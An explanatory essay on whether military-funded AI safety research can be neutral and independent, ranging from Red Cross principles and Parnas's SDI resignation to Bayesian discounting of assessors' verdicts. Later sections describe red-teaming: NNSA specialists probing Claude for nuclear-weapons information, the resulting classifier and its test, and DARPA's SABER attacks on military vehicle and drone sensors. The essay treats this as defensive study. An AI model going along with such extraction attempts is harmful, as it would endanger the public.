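# Neutrality and Independence of AI Safety Research Tied to the Military

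## What neutrality and independence mean for military-linked AI safety work

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how their makers and users can prevent it. Some of this research has ties to the military. Defence ministries pay universities and companies to do it, military programmes do it with their own staff, and firms that sell AI to armed forces also publish research on its dangers. Supporters point out that armies are adopting AI anyway and need competent people to check it. Critics doubt that anyone can judge a system fairly while depending on the institution that wants to use it. Much of the argument depends on the words "neutral" and "independent", which people often use interchangeably although they mean different things.

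On 14 July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced awards of up to $200 million each to the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", software that carries out chains of tasks with little supervision, for a range of military missions (CDAO, 2025). The office also praised such companies for their work on the risks of advanced AI.

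Some of the four, Anthropic above all, had built their names partly on safety research. Anthropic's announcement made that research part of the case for buying its model, Claude, by citing "rigorous safety testing" as one reason it suited sensitive national security work. Claude already ran on classified networks through the software firm Palantir, but Anthropic was now dealing with the Pentagon directly, under a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a binding agreement for research and prototypes that is exempt from some of the rules on ordinary government contracts. The two sides fell out in early 2026 over limits on military use, and DW reported that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its later deals.

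Suppose one of these companies publishes a finding that its model is safe for some task. The work may be excellent, but the company and one of its large customers both have an interest in the result. A reader might want to know four things, each of which has to be answered separately: whether the company has taken a side in a conflict, whether the customer can block a bad result, whether the company is as strict with its own model as with a competitor's, and whether anyone abroad will believe the finding.

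### Five terms

Neutrality means taking no side in a conflict and appearing to take none. Independence means that the funder, customer or developer does not control what a researcher asks, finds and publishes. Impartiality means judging by the same standard regardless of who gains or loses from the result. A finding is credible to the extent that a given audience believes it, and trustworthy to the extent that it deserves to be believed.

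The Red Cross has long experience in distinguishing impartiality, neutrality and independence, because its staff work between opposing armies that each want their support. *Our Fundamental Principles*, the current official wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines impartiality as helping people according to need alone, whatever their nationality, religion or politics. Neutrality means staying out of hostilities and political controversies in order to keep "the confidence of all". Independence means that national Red Cross societies, which assist their governments and obey their countries' laws, must keep enough autonomy to act on the movement's principles.

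Jean Pictet distinguished neutrality from impartiality in his 1979 commentary on the Red Cross principles for the ICRC. A neutral person, he wrote, refuses to make a judgment, while an impartial person judges by existing rules. An AI safety assessor's job is to judge whether a system is safe, so the assessor can be neutral about the war but not, in Pictet's sense, about the system.

Even neutrality about the war is hard to reconcile with most military-linked safety work. Plattner (1996), in *ICRC neutrality and neutrality in humanitarian assistance*, described neutrality as a duty to avoid any act that people might interpret as furthering one party's interests in a conflict or endangering the other's. An engineer who repairs a fault in one army's target-recognition software may care only about the civilians the fault would have killed, but she has still given that army a better weapon, and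 its enemy will see it that way. In Plattner's account, a neutral state gives military assistance to neither belligerent and applies the same rules to both in any dealings it maintains with them. The engineer could abstain by not working with any armed forces, or treat both armies equally by offering them the same tests. But if the tests improve weapons, that offer starts to look like military assistance to both.

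A serious reply to this comes from the Red Cross's own history, since its national societies began as helpers of army medical services. A medic who treats one army's wounded may send some of them back to fight, yet the Geneva Conventions protect medics on the battlefield so long as they commit no acts harmful to the enemy. Researchers whose work prevents accidents might claim a similar standing. But states negotiated the medics' position and attached duties to it, and AI researchers have no such agreement. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warned in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that universities, companies and even individual researchers could become lawful military targets if armed forces turn their work into AI weapons, because the law is unclear on the question.

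Independence without neutrality is easier to find. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, is one example. Test and evaluation is the military's process for finding out whether a system works and is safe, before and during use. Operational testing is done in the field, under realistic combat conditions. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces, makes the director and staff independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons. The director can take a view directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, can see any departmental record the director considers necessary, and must send Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if the original is secret.

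The office is still part of the war effort. DOT&E's motto is "Weapons That Work — Faster". The President can remove the director, though he must give Congress his reasons, and a 2025 amendment requires the director to make sure that testing supports the objectives of the defence acquisition system. That amendment may also reduce the office's independence, because acquisition managers who want speed above all could cite it against a director who wants a longer and harder test. Still, the office's testers are independent of the buyers, since they can fail a missile without the buyers' permission, and they can be impartial among contractors by holding them all to the same standard. They are also on the American side and are not expected to pretend otherwise.

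Neutrality, impartiality and independence can also occur in other combinations. An engineer in a weapons programme who holds every system to the same standard but has no say over whether her superiors release the results is impartial but not independent. A campaign group that takes no government money and opposes all military AI is independent, and possibly neutral between two armies, but it is not impartial, because it judges systems before seeing the test results. A state laboratory in a country outside the war can be neutral but not independent if a ministry decides what it may publish. Pictet's example of partiality was a relief worker who favours a friend over a stranger, which can happen even in a neutral organisation.

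Credibility differs from these properties because it depends partly on the audience. The ICRC's legal casebook gives an example from the committee's early history. The committee did not at first intend to send staff into the field, but the national societies of countries at war asked it to because people saw those societies as too close to their own authorities. The societies may well have been scrupulous, but that did not make them credible to people who had no way to check.

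The Red Cross values neutrality for the access it brings. The ICRC's *Red Cross and Red Crescent Principles* explicitly describes neutrality as a means, not an end, and Plattner makes the same point. This suggests that an AI assessor's need for neutrality depends on whom the assessor has to convince. An assessor who hopes two rival governments will both accept a finding probably needs to be neutral, while a test office that reports to its own parliament does not.

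### How close the ties are

The term "military-funded" covers arrangements that have little in common. The table lists them by how closely the researcher is tied to the military, starting with the loosest tie.

| Tie | What it involves | What the military side can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | Money for a person, field or institution, with no set product | Whether to renew the money |
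| Contract with deliverables | Money for named products or reports | Which questions to ask, by when, and often what the researcher may publish |
| Supplier testing its own product | A company checks what it sells to the military | Whether to buy on the strength of the company's word |
| Cleared staff inside a programme | Researchers with security clearances work with the programme's people and data | Access, daily tasks and the release of findings |
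| Government test body | State officials test what the state buys | Who leads the body, and its budget |

In funded work, a military body pays outsiders through grants or contracts, and the research happens outside the military programme. Embedded work happens inside the programme, usually with its data, clearances and chain of command. A company can fall into several categories at once. The July 2025 agreements were contracts with deliverables. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported, from documents the outlet had sued to obtain, that the agreements also called on the companies to forecast the risks of their own products and that a later amendment placed OpenAI engineers with the military.

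Funding is the loosest tie, and it may be less of a threat than it looks, if the Red Cross is any guide. According to the ICRC's annual report for 2025, donors gave it about 1.76 billion Swiss francs, 84% of it from governments and the European Commission. Firstpost reported in November 2025 that the United States was still its largest donor. Some of those governments fight wars in which the ICRC claims to be neutral. So money from a state, even one at war, does not by itself rule out neutrality or independence. The terms of the funding matter a good deal. The ICRC's *Our partnership approach* explains that governments can give core contributions without earmarks or restrict a gift to a region or an activity, and in 2025 the share without such restrictions was 45%. The ICRC also has many donors, whereas an AI laboratory funded only by one defence ministry has no other government to turn to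 when that ministry dislikes a result.

Pictet still warned in the ICRC commentary that the movement could not let anyone change its course by giving or withholding money, even indirectly, and he observed that authorities tend to want more oversight the more they give. He also thought that written rules were an unreliable guide to practice. Government appointees on one national society's board might act as they see fit, while another society with faultless statutes might give in to pressure that leaves no written record. Similarly, a clause in a research contract that guarantees the right to publish is worth having, but a researcher who needs the contract renewed next year may not use it.

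In the lower rows of the table, the military side gains control over secrecy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a university AI laboratory can come under classification rules that limit what it publishes, whom it hires and which foreign colleagues it works with. They propose that institutions disclose military funding and affiliations, and commit to keeping civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money separate. Disclosure lets readers find out which row of the table a finding came from, which many cannot do now, but it does not make anyone independent.

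A supplier that tests its own product has an interest in selling it, whether or not the buyer is a military. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she argued for independent assessment. In the sense that fits her argument, an independent assessor answers to neither the builder nor the user of a system.

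Closeness to the military gives it more ways to influence a finding, but whether it uses them depends on law, contract terms, and the people involved. The table is therefore not a ranking from most independent to least. The Pentagon's test director, in the bottom row, is as close to the military as anyone can be, yet by law has more access and a more direct line to senior leadership than a professor in the second row could negotiate. The supplier in the middle row is outside the chain of command but has the strongest motive to find its product safe.

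### Discounting a verdict

Readers have to decide how much to believe an assessment, usually without knowing how it was done. Some arithmetic helps, and the figures below are invented for illustration.

A reader thinks a military AI system is 70% likely to be safe. Two assessors might examine it. The careful one passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The friendly one, who wants to please the buyer, passes 98% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. Neither lies outright, but the friendly assessor gives systems the benefit of the doubt and chooses easier tests.

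If 700 of 1,000 such systems are safe and 300 are not, the careful assessor passes 665 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones, so 665 of 725 passes are correct, or about 92%. The friendly assessor passes 686 safe systems and 180 unsafe ones, so 686 of 866 passes are correct, or about 79%.

| Assessor | Reader's belief that the system is safe, before | After a "safe" verdict | After an "unsafe" verdict |
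|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | about 92% | about 13% |
| Customer-friendly | 70% | about 79% | about 10% |

The last column is the share of failed systems that are safe. The careful assessor fails 35 safe systems and 240 unsafe ones, so the share is 35 out of 275, or about 13%. The friendly assessor fails 14 safe systems and 120 unsafe ones, so the share is 14 out of 134, or about 10%.

The rule behind these numbers is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

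odds after a "safe" verdict = odds before × (pass rate for safe systems ÷ pass rate for unsafe systems)

Before the verdict, the odds of safety are 7 to 3. A "safe" verdict from the careful assessor multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, and one from the friendly assessor multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. A multiplier of 1 would mean that the reader had learned nothing. For an "unsafe" verdict, the reader uses the rates at which each assessor gives that verdict instead, and the odds shrink by a factor of 16 with the careful assessor and 20 with the friendly one.

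A reader learns far more from a friendly assessor's criticism of a system than from the same assessor's praise, so a conflict of interest is no reason to throw a finding away unread. For example, Paul Lushenko, who co-wrote the paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, works at the US Army War College. The paper, which carries the usual disclaimer that it does not give the Army's position, warns that AI weapons may be unreliable and may escalate conflicts. A reader has more reason to take that warning seriously from him than to be reassured by an Army author who found no problem.

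The friendly assessor's warnings are more informative but rarer. Of the 300 unsafe systems, the careful assessor catches 240 and the friendly one catches 120. An army that relies on the friendly assessor will therefore put 180 unsafe systems into use, when the number could have been 60. More informative warnings about other systems don't protect the people near those 180. If the customer can also keep the warnings secret, outsiders will see only the favorable assessments.

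The lesson also depends on why the assessor is biased, because criticism is strong evidence when it goes against the critic's interests. A company that tests a competitor's model has a motive to fail it. Suppose it passes only 60% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If a reader starts out 70% confident that the model is safe, an "unsafe" verdict lowers that confidence to about 51%, while a "safe" verdict raises it to about 93%.

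Readers often cannot tell which kind of assessor did the work. If both kinds seem equally likely, a "safe" verdict raises the reader's confidence in safety from 70% to about 85%. If the assessor is in fact the careful kind, the verdict justifies 92% confidence. The seven-point gap between the assessor's trustworthiness and its credibility exists because it cannot prove its care to an outsider. A laboratory can become more trustworthy by testing better, but to become more credible it has to let other people see the contract, the test data, or a record of past failures that it published.

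### Audiences and positions

Different audiences bring different assumptions to the same assessor. The public may know only that the Pentagon paid for the work. AI researchers can read the methods if those are public. Affected populations, who live where a military system is used and may be harmed by it, may have their own reasons to doubt anything an army tells them. Officials in a rival state may assume that an American assessor passes every American system, in which case a "safe" verdict leaves their estimate unchanged at 70%.

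There are four competing views on how safety researchers should respond to military involvement. Some people think researchers should decline military money. Others think they should work inside the programmes, where the data and decision-makers are. A third group thinks they should accept the work on conditions that protect their independence. A fourth thinks assessment should belong to no side, so assessors should be neutral as well as independent.

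## The case for declining military money

Benjamin Kuipers, an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan who has worked on AI for more than fifty years, takes no money from military agencies. His position dates to the Vietnam War, when he decided to apply for conscientious objector status, according to a profile in Swarthmore magazine. When he finished his doctorate in the late 1970s, the only funding available was for work on smart cruise missiles. He turned it down and waited for a civilian funder.

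Many scientists would refuse to work on a missile. Fewer would refuse military money for harmless or useful work, as Kuipers does. He has lectured on "Why I don't take military funding", and Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, quoted his reasons. They form an argument in four steps:

1. Scientists should not help to build weapons such as the cruise missile.
2. Military agencies also pay for good work. "Certainly there is virtuous research funded by military agencies," he said.
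3. Refusing the money is "a testimony", a belief that a person declares through conduct, and a testimony "has to be clear and visible to be useful".
4. A scientist who takes the money for benign projects does not send a clear message to others.

Kuipers therefore refuses all military money. He concedes a good deal in step 2, since he does not claim that military money spoils research or that every grant leads to a death. His argument depends mostly on step 4, which is plausible. Anyone can check a rule of "no military money" against a list of grants, while a rule of "only good projects" depends on the scientist's own opinion of each one. The drawback is that Kuipers must turn down work he believes in, which could include work to make a dangerous system safer.

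### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars") was meant to do this by destroying missiles in flight. In May 1985, the SDI office invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing the defence would need. The panel paid its nine members $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

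Parnas had no objection to defence work. He held security clearances, had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and was a consultant to the Naval Research Laboratory. He recalled in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987) that officials had told him SDI was a way out of the arms race. He resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called it the first known resignation by a scientist hired by the SDI office.

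In *SDI* (1988), Parnas described the panel's job as recommending research that would solve the computing problems of a space-based defence. That wording presupposes that the problems can be solved. The office had not asked whether anyone could ever have good reason to trust the software, but Parnas answered that question in eight short essays, which he submitted with his resignation and then published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

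Parnas began with the difference between software and other engineering. In an analogue device, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers can test it at some points and use mathematics to cover the rest. Software has too many separate states to test them all, and a program that works in one state may fail in the next. In practice, programmers make military software reliable by correcting it in use. Parnas described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls.

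This method would not work for missile defence, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the program. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and the attack might destroy an unpredictable part of the computer network. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which in this case nobody could write with confidence. He also dismissed artificial intelligence, arguing that its rules of thumb do not produce systems people can trust. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

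Parnas's claim is about assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe and fit for its intended use. He pointed out in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that if the United States could not trust the shield, it would have to keep the nuclear deterrent that the shield was meant to make unnecessary. He therefore did not have to show that the shield would fail.

In the last essay, Parnas wrote that several people had told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research. He asked whether that was honest towards the public, which was paying for the hope of protection. Nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software, he wrote, and "All of its members stand to profit from continuation of the program." In an interview two years later, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*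 (1987), he said that scientists who knew Reagan's shield was not real kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends had written to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He thought they said this without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted.

Defenders of the programme told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had judged a still undeveloped concept too hastily, and that the panel existed to explore problems and try to solve them. In February 1986, the SDI office released the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), in which a panel from industry, government and academia concluded that the necessary computing and software were within reach.

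The charge of haste is weak against Parnas's argument because more study would not have let the panel test a system in a nuclear war. It would be fairer if he had only made a forecast about one design. His critics could have replied that armed forces already rely on systems nobody has tried in such a war, including the missiles meant to deter one. But missiles can deter an enemy who only fears that they might work, while a country that gives them up for a missile shield has to be nearly certain that the shield will work.

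Parnas warned Congress in December 1985 that the software would be open to catastrophic failure, as Michael Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). Meanwhile, scientists at American universities organised a pledge to refuse SDI funds. The pledge was narrower than Kuipers's rule, since signatories could still take other military money.

Some opponents of SDI disliked the campaign. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, wrote that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues over their choice of sponsors. Philip Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that research was already political, because research funds "do not come out of a vacuum" and an administration decides where they go. He was right about the funds, but that does not settle whether colleagues should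 pressure one another. A pledge binds only those who sign it, although a graduate student whose supervisor has signed may not feel free to refuse.

### Complicity, corruption and appearance

People who decline military money tend to conflate three arguments. The complicity argument is that the work helps kill people. The corruption argument is that the money biases the researcher's judgement. The appearance argument is that other people will stop believing the researcher, however good the work is. One way to separate these arguments is to ask which would still be reasons to refuse the money if the research were correct, complete and honestly reported.

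Complicity remains a problem even when the research is good, and may be a greater one, because an army can do more with good research than with bad. The same is true of safety research, since commanders may use a targeting system more often once an engineer has made it reliable.

*The implicated scientist*, by the Montreal AI researchers Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), argues that researchers can be implicated in military harm even if they never work on weapons. It borrows the idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it. In the paper's view, even basic research implicates scientists if a military agency pays for it, because it brings universities and armed forces closer together and helps knowledge and staff move between them. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reached a similar finding about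 the university's partnership with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, noting that security agencies have long funded research with no apparent link to weapons because they expect to use it one day.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that most people are implicated, in this sense, in several harmful systems at once, and they say they do not mean to assign blame. A researcher therefore needs some further test to decide which grants to refuse. John Horgan, in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, describes a grant that counts against refusing all military money. In 1968, the Pentagon's research agency funded the political scientist Gene Sharp, who used the grant to begin a series of books on non-violent resistance. Protesters who brought down governments in Serbia and Tunisia reportedly drew on those books.

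The complicity argument also assumes that the military in question does more harm than good. Joanna Bryson's *Why I took military funding* (2016) starts from the premise that any society has to secure its own survival. Someone who agrees and believes that a particular army protects people from invasion may be proud to have helped it. Parnas himself told his interviewer that he admired countries such as Switzerland, whose forces threaten only invaders, and that he would not rule out working on weapons in future.

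Flawless research leaves little room for a funder to corrupt the findings, but the funder can still influence which questions are asked. The SDI panel could have drawn up a perfect list of the problems to be solved without telling the public that the goal was out of reach. In The Scientist's *A Transversable Path*, a former Pentagon contracting officer admitted being "appalled at the power I wielded as a mere junior officer" over full professors. Horgan had a milder experience in 2005, when a defence contractor paid him for ideas about fighting terrorism. The only idea he thought would work was to circulate Sharp's writings, and it was the only one the contractor rejected, calling it "too political".

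These are anecdotes, and Parnas's own experience points the other way. He expected to lose all his military contracts after he spoke out, but he kept them. He was an eminent scientist, though, and a junior researcher could not count on the same treatment. Researchers have since looked for a more general pattern in the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals.

The appearance argument applies even to flawless research, because outsiders can see who paid for the research but cannot see that it is flawless. Kuipers makes a related argument in his testimony, but he is concerned with what his conduct conveys to people about military work, not with whether they believe his results.

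Refusing military money may also make a researcher less credible to the officers who decide whether to use a system, even if it makes the researcher more credible to the public or to people abroad. When Parnas criticised SDI, he took care to tell readers that, unlike many other academic critics, he had never objected to defence research. A general can dismiss the same criticism from a lifelong pacifist as something pacifists always say.

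A researcher's reason for refusing military money determines what could change their mind. A contract that guarantees the right to publish partly addresses the worry that the money will corrupt the research, and open data may ease the worry that the research will look corrupt. Neither measure addresses a researcher's belief that the work helps to kill people.

### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Recent refusals in AI are mainly about complicity. In a paper presented at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia urged researchers to avoid military funding and collaborations where they can, and to look instead to civilian science agencies, professional societies, foundations they trust, companies with an ethical mission, or crowdfunding. They also recommended unions, strikes and whistleblowing. In a survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research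 centre, AI professionals' most common reasons for not working on Pentagon projects were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and concern about causing harm.

Staff at large technology companies have mostly campaigned against their employers' contracts, which is different from a scientist turning down a grant. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe two such campaigns. In No Tech for Apartheid, workers at Google and Amazon have held sit-ins, publicised the companies' cloud contracts with the Israeli government and military, and called for an embargo on AI arms. At Microsoft, the No Azure for Apartheid campaign objected to the company storing surveillance data on Palestinians for an Israeli army unit. The two researchers credit the campaign with helping to force Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

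Even when workers persuade a company to decline military money, the refusal may not last. In 2018, Google's workers pressed the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which applied computer vision to military drones. That slowed Google's return to defence work but did not prevent it, and Google was one of the four companies that received Pentagon awards in July 2025. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was over limits on use under a contract it had already taken, so it was not a refusal of this kind.

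### What refusing costs

A researcher who declines military work may lose the chance to warn people who could act. In *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989), Nathaniel Borenstein, a self-described pacifist, recounts telling a military officer that some of the officer's ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that this was a reason to come: "If there are dangers, we want to make sure we know about them." Parnas's career also suggests that insiders can do some good. In 1971, he reviewed a new Navy computer, found the design inept, and joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in a campaign that took several years to convince senior officers that the project was a waste of money.

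Researchers who decline military money can answer that Parnas argued against SDI from the general properties of software, not from secret information, so anyone could check his reasoning. But he knew how programmers repair military software in the field because he had spent years working on it. If every careful person in the profession had always refused such work, there would have been nobody to write those essays.

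Declining the money may also leave the job to someone less careful. In the earlier invented example, an army that replaced the careful assessor with the customer-friendly one would put 120 more unsafe systems into service for every 1,000 it considered.

The abstainers' best answer is that the army may need the careful assessor's reputation to get funding. Suppose that a parliament knows which assessor did the work and will pay only for systems that are at least 90% likely to be safe. In the same example, only a pass from the careful assessor, not the friendly one, meets that standard. If the careful assessor refuses, the parliament funds nothing, so neither the unsafe systems nor the safe ones enter service. Whether refusal protects anyone therefore depends on whether the customer would go ahead without the careful assessor.

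The SDI office still went ahead, and within eight months it had a panel report in favour of the software. But resigning brought Parnas extensive press coverage and a hearing in Congress, which a dissenting note inside the panel might never have done. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but the programme had many other critics and the Cold War was ending, so it is unclear from this outcome how much his refusal achieved.

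Some researchers can refuse military money more easily than others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Funding and Scientific Research* summarises the argument of Subrata Ghoshroy, a missile-defence whistleblower who put the Pentagon's share of university research funding at 72% in electrical engineering and 30% in mathematics and computer science. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge that early-career researchers have less freedom than tenured professors, and that foreign students may face extra risks if they protest. They advise those who cannot avoid military money to examine how their work serves military aims and to consider collective ways to sabotage that contribution. This is poor advice for a safety assessor, because an army that suspected sabotage would have good reason to ignore the assessor's warnings, including the true ones.

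Civilian funders have interests too. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that large technology companies contribute around a quarter of the papers at AI conferences and have considerable influence over what the field studies, and several of those companies sell to armed forces. A researcher who replaces a Pentagon grant with a grant from one of them may be doing work that is just as close to military use. Researchers who decline military money can reply that a civilian science agency or a medical charity does not use the results in a war, which is a good answer for someone worried about complicity. Someone who refuses military money to protect their judgement has to ask the same questions of every funder, including which findings it would prefer and whether it can stop publication.

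## The case for doing safety work inside military programmes

Researchers who work inside military programmes usually start by predicting that armed forces will use AI no matter who refuses to help them. Events in 2026 support this prediction, because the Pentagon kept using AI after one supplier's refusal, though it changed which models it used. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the contract ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. DW reported that in May the Pentagon signed agreements for those networks with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. By October, it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Courts had by then given conflicting rulings on the government's measures against the company.

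The prediction that someone else will do the work could excuse almost any job, so it does not by itself justify working inside military programmes. Supporters also need to show that dangerous failures appear only with real data and real missions, and that only people with security clearances can see them.

There is some evidence for both claims. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that a person who controls the input to an AI system can manipulate its behaviour. Later work covered attacks that corrupt the training data, physical patterns that hide an object from a recognition system, and ways to steal a model. But researchers have tested these attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concedes in its programme description *SABER* that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

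An outside laboratory cannot fill that gap without the vehicles, the sensor data and some idea of the missions. The Intercept found that the 2025 contracts let the AI companies receive some of this, including test data for military uses and briefings on operations and threats. A supplier without such access may not know how its product is being used. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools were involved in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A researcher with security clearance inside the command might have known, but might not have been allowed to tell him.

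The argument is strongest for faults that depend on a particular sensor, mission or classified fact. It does not cover every failure. Parnas, for example, needed no secret data to show that nobody could adequately test a missile shield.

### Neutrality as the wrong goal

Some supporters go further and argue that people in a democracy have a duty to help its armed forces. OpenAI took this position in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which defends its deal for classified networks. The company wrote that it believes "strongly in democracy", that potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems, and that the people defending the United States should have the best tools. On this view, a researcher who stays neutral between a democracy and a dictatorship that threatens it makes a moral mistake. Bryson used a similar premise to defend taking military money, but the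 duty argument also implies that people need an excuse for refusing to help.

If the argument is right, it justifies taking a side but not assessing that side's weapons leniently, because its soldiers will have to rely on them. An assessor who wants her own army to win therefore has good reason to be independent and impartial, even though she has given up neutrality. A person can also accept a duty to help a democracy defend itself without accepting one to help with every campaign its government orders. When a company makes the argument, it has a financial interest in the conclusion, because it sells what it says there is a duty to supply.

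Critics of the arrangement also appeal to democracy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the state is responsible for decisions about targeting and about limits on its military use of AI, and that it worried her to see companies making them. A defender of inside work could reply that elected officials approve these contracts and can end them. That reply is stronger when researchers only advise commanders than when they can overrule them.

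### A filter for nuclear questions

The need for specialists with security clearances is most obvious in a project between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear bomb. The people best able to recognise a dangerous answer could not explain to uncleared staff why it was dangerous.

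In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it reveal harmful information, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year, the agency gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could use. The team turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

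The two sides then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 prompts (the figure is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

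In the preliminary test that Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so:

share of weapons queries × 5.2% = 3.8%

The share of weapons queries is about 73%, so a test of 300 prompts would contain roughly 219 of them and 81 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms among 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but by a standard statistical bound the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, even if the prompts resembled real conversations.

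A small false-alarm rate matters because few people who ask about nuclear subjects want a bomb. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 such conversations are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag 999 harmless ones, so about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a portion of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real use, and it would struggle to count the misses because nobody knows how many unflagged conversations were dangerous.

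Even so, Anthropic could not have written the list of warning signs alone, and the NNSA does not run Claude. The project also avoided the usual conflict of interest on the government's side. The filter restricts the public's use of Claude, not the agency's own work. The agency wants to stop outsiders from learning how to build nuclear weapons, so an NNSA specialist who found a leak in the filter had every reason to report it.

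The collaboration was less secure politically. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. The dispute was over surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than nuclear safeguards, but it also put the nuclear project in doubt. Researchers who depend on government access can lose it over a dispute they have no part in.

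### Attacking the army's own machines

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) also looks for failures that the military itself has reason to fear. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, told DARPA's news service that there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for weaknesses. DARPA plans to build a red team to serve as a model for others, able to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

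*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's answers to prospective bidders, describes the method. DARPA chooses several contractors and combines them into one team, so a company that knows only hacking can bid and rely on others for physical tricks. The team attacks a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (a laser-based sensor) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. It has to consider several sensors because a pattern that fools a camera may not affect lidar. DARPA also varies how much the team knows about each system to find out how much an attacker's success depends on inside information.

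Bastian was especially concerned that an enemy might combine attacks that researchers have so far studied separately. A university group can test a printed pattern on a public image-recognition model, but it can't find out what happens when someone hacks a military drone and blinds its thermal camera in the same attack.

An army has a strong incentive to find such faults before its enemy does, so SABER's purpose is believable even to a reader who distrusts the Pentagon. But the programme covers only failures that an adversary causes. A drone could withstand every attack and still mistake a farmer for a fighter, or work perfectly in an operation that should never have taken place. DARPA's descriptions of the programme also explain the red team's purpose but don't report its findings.

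### OpenAI's cleared researchers

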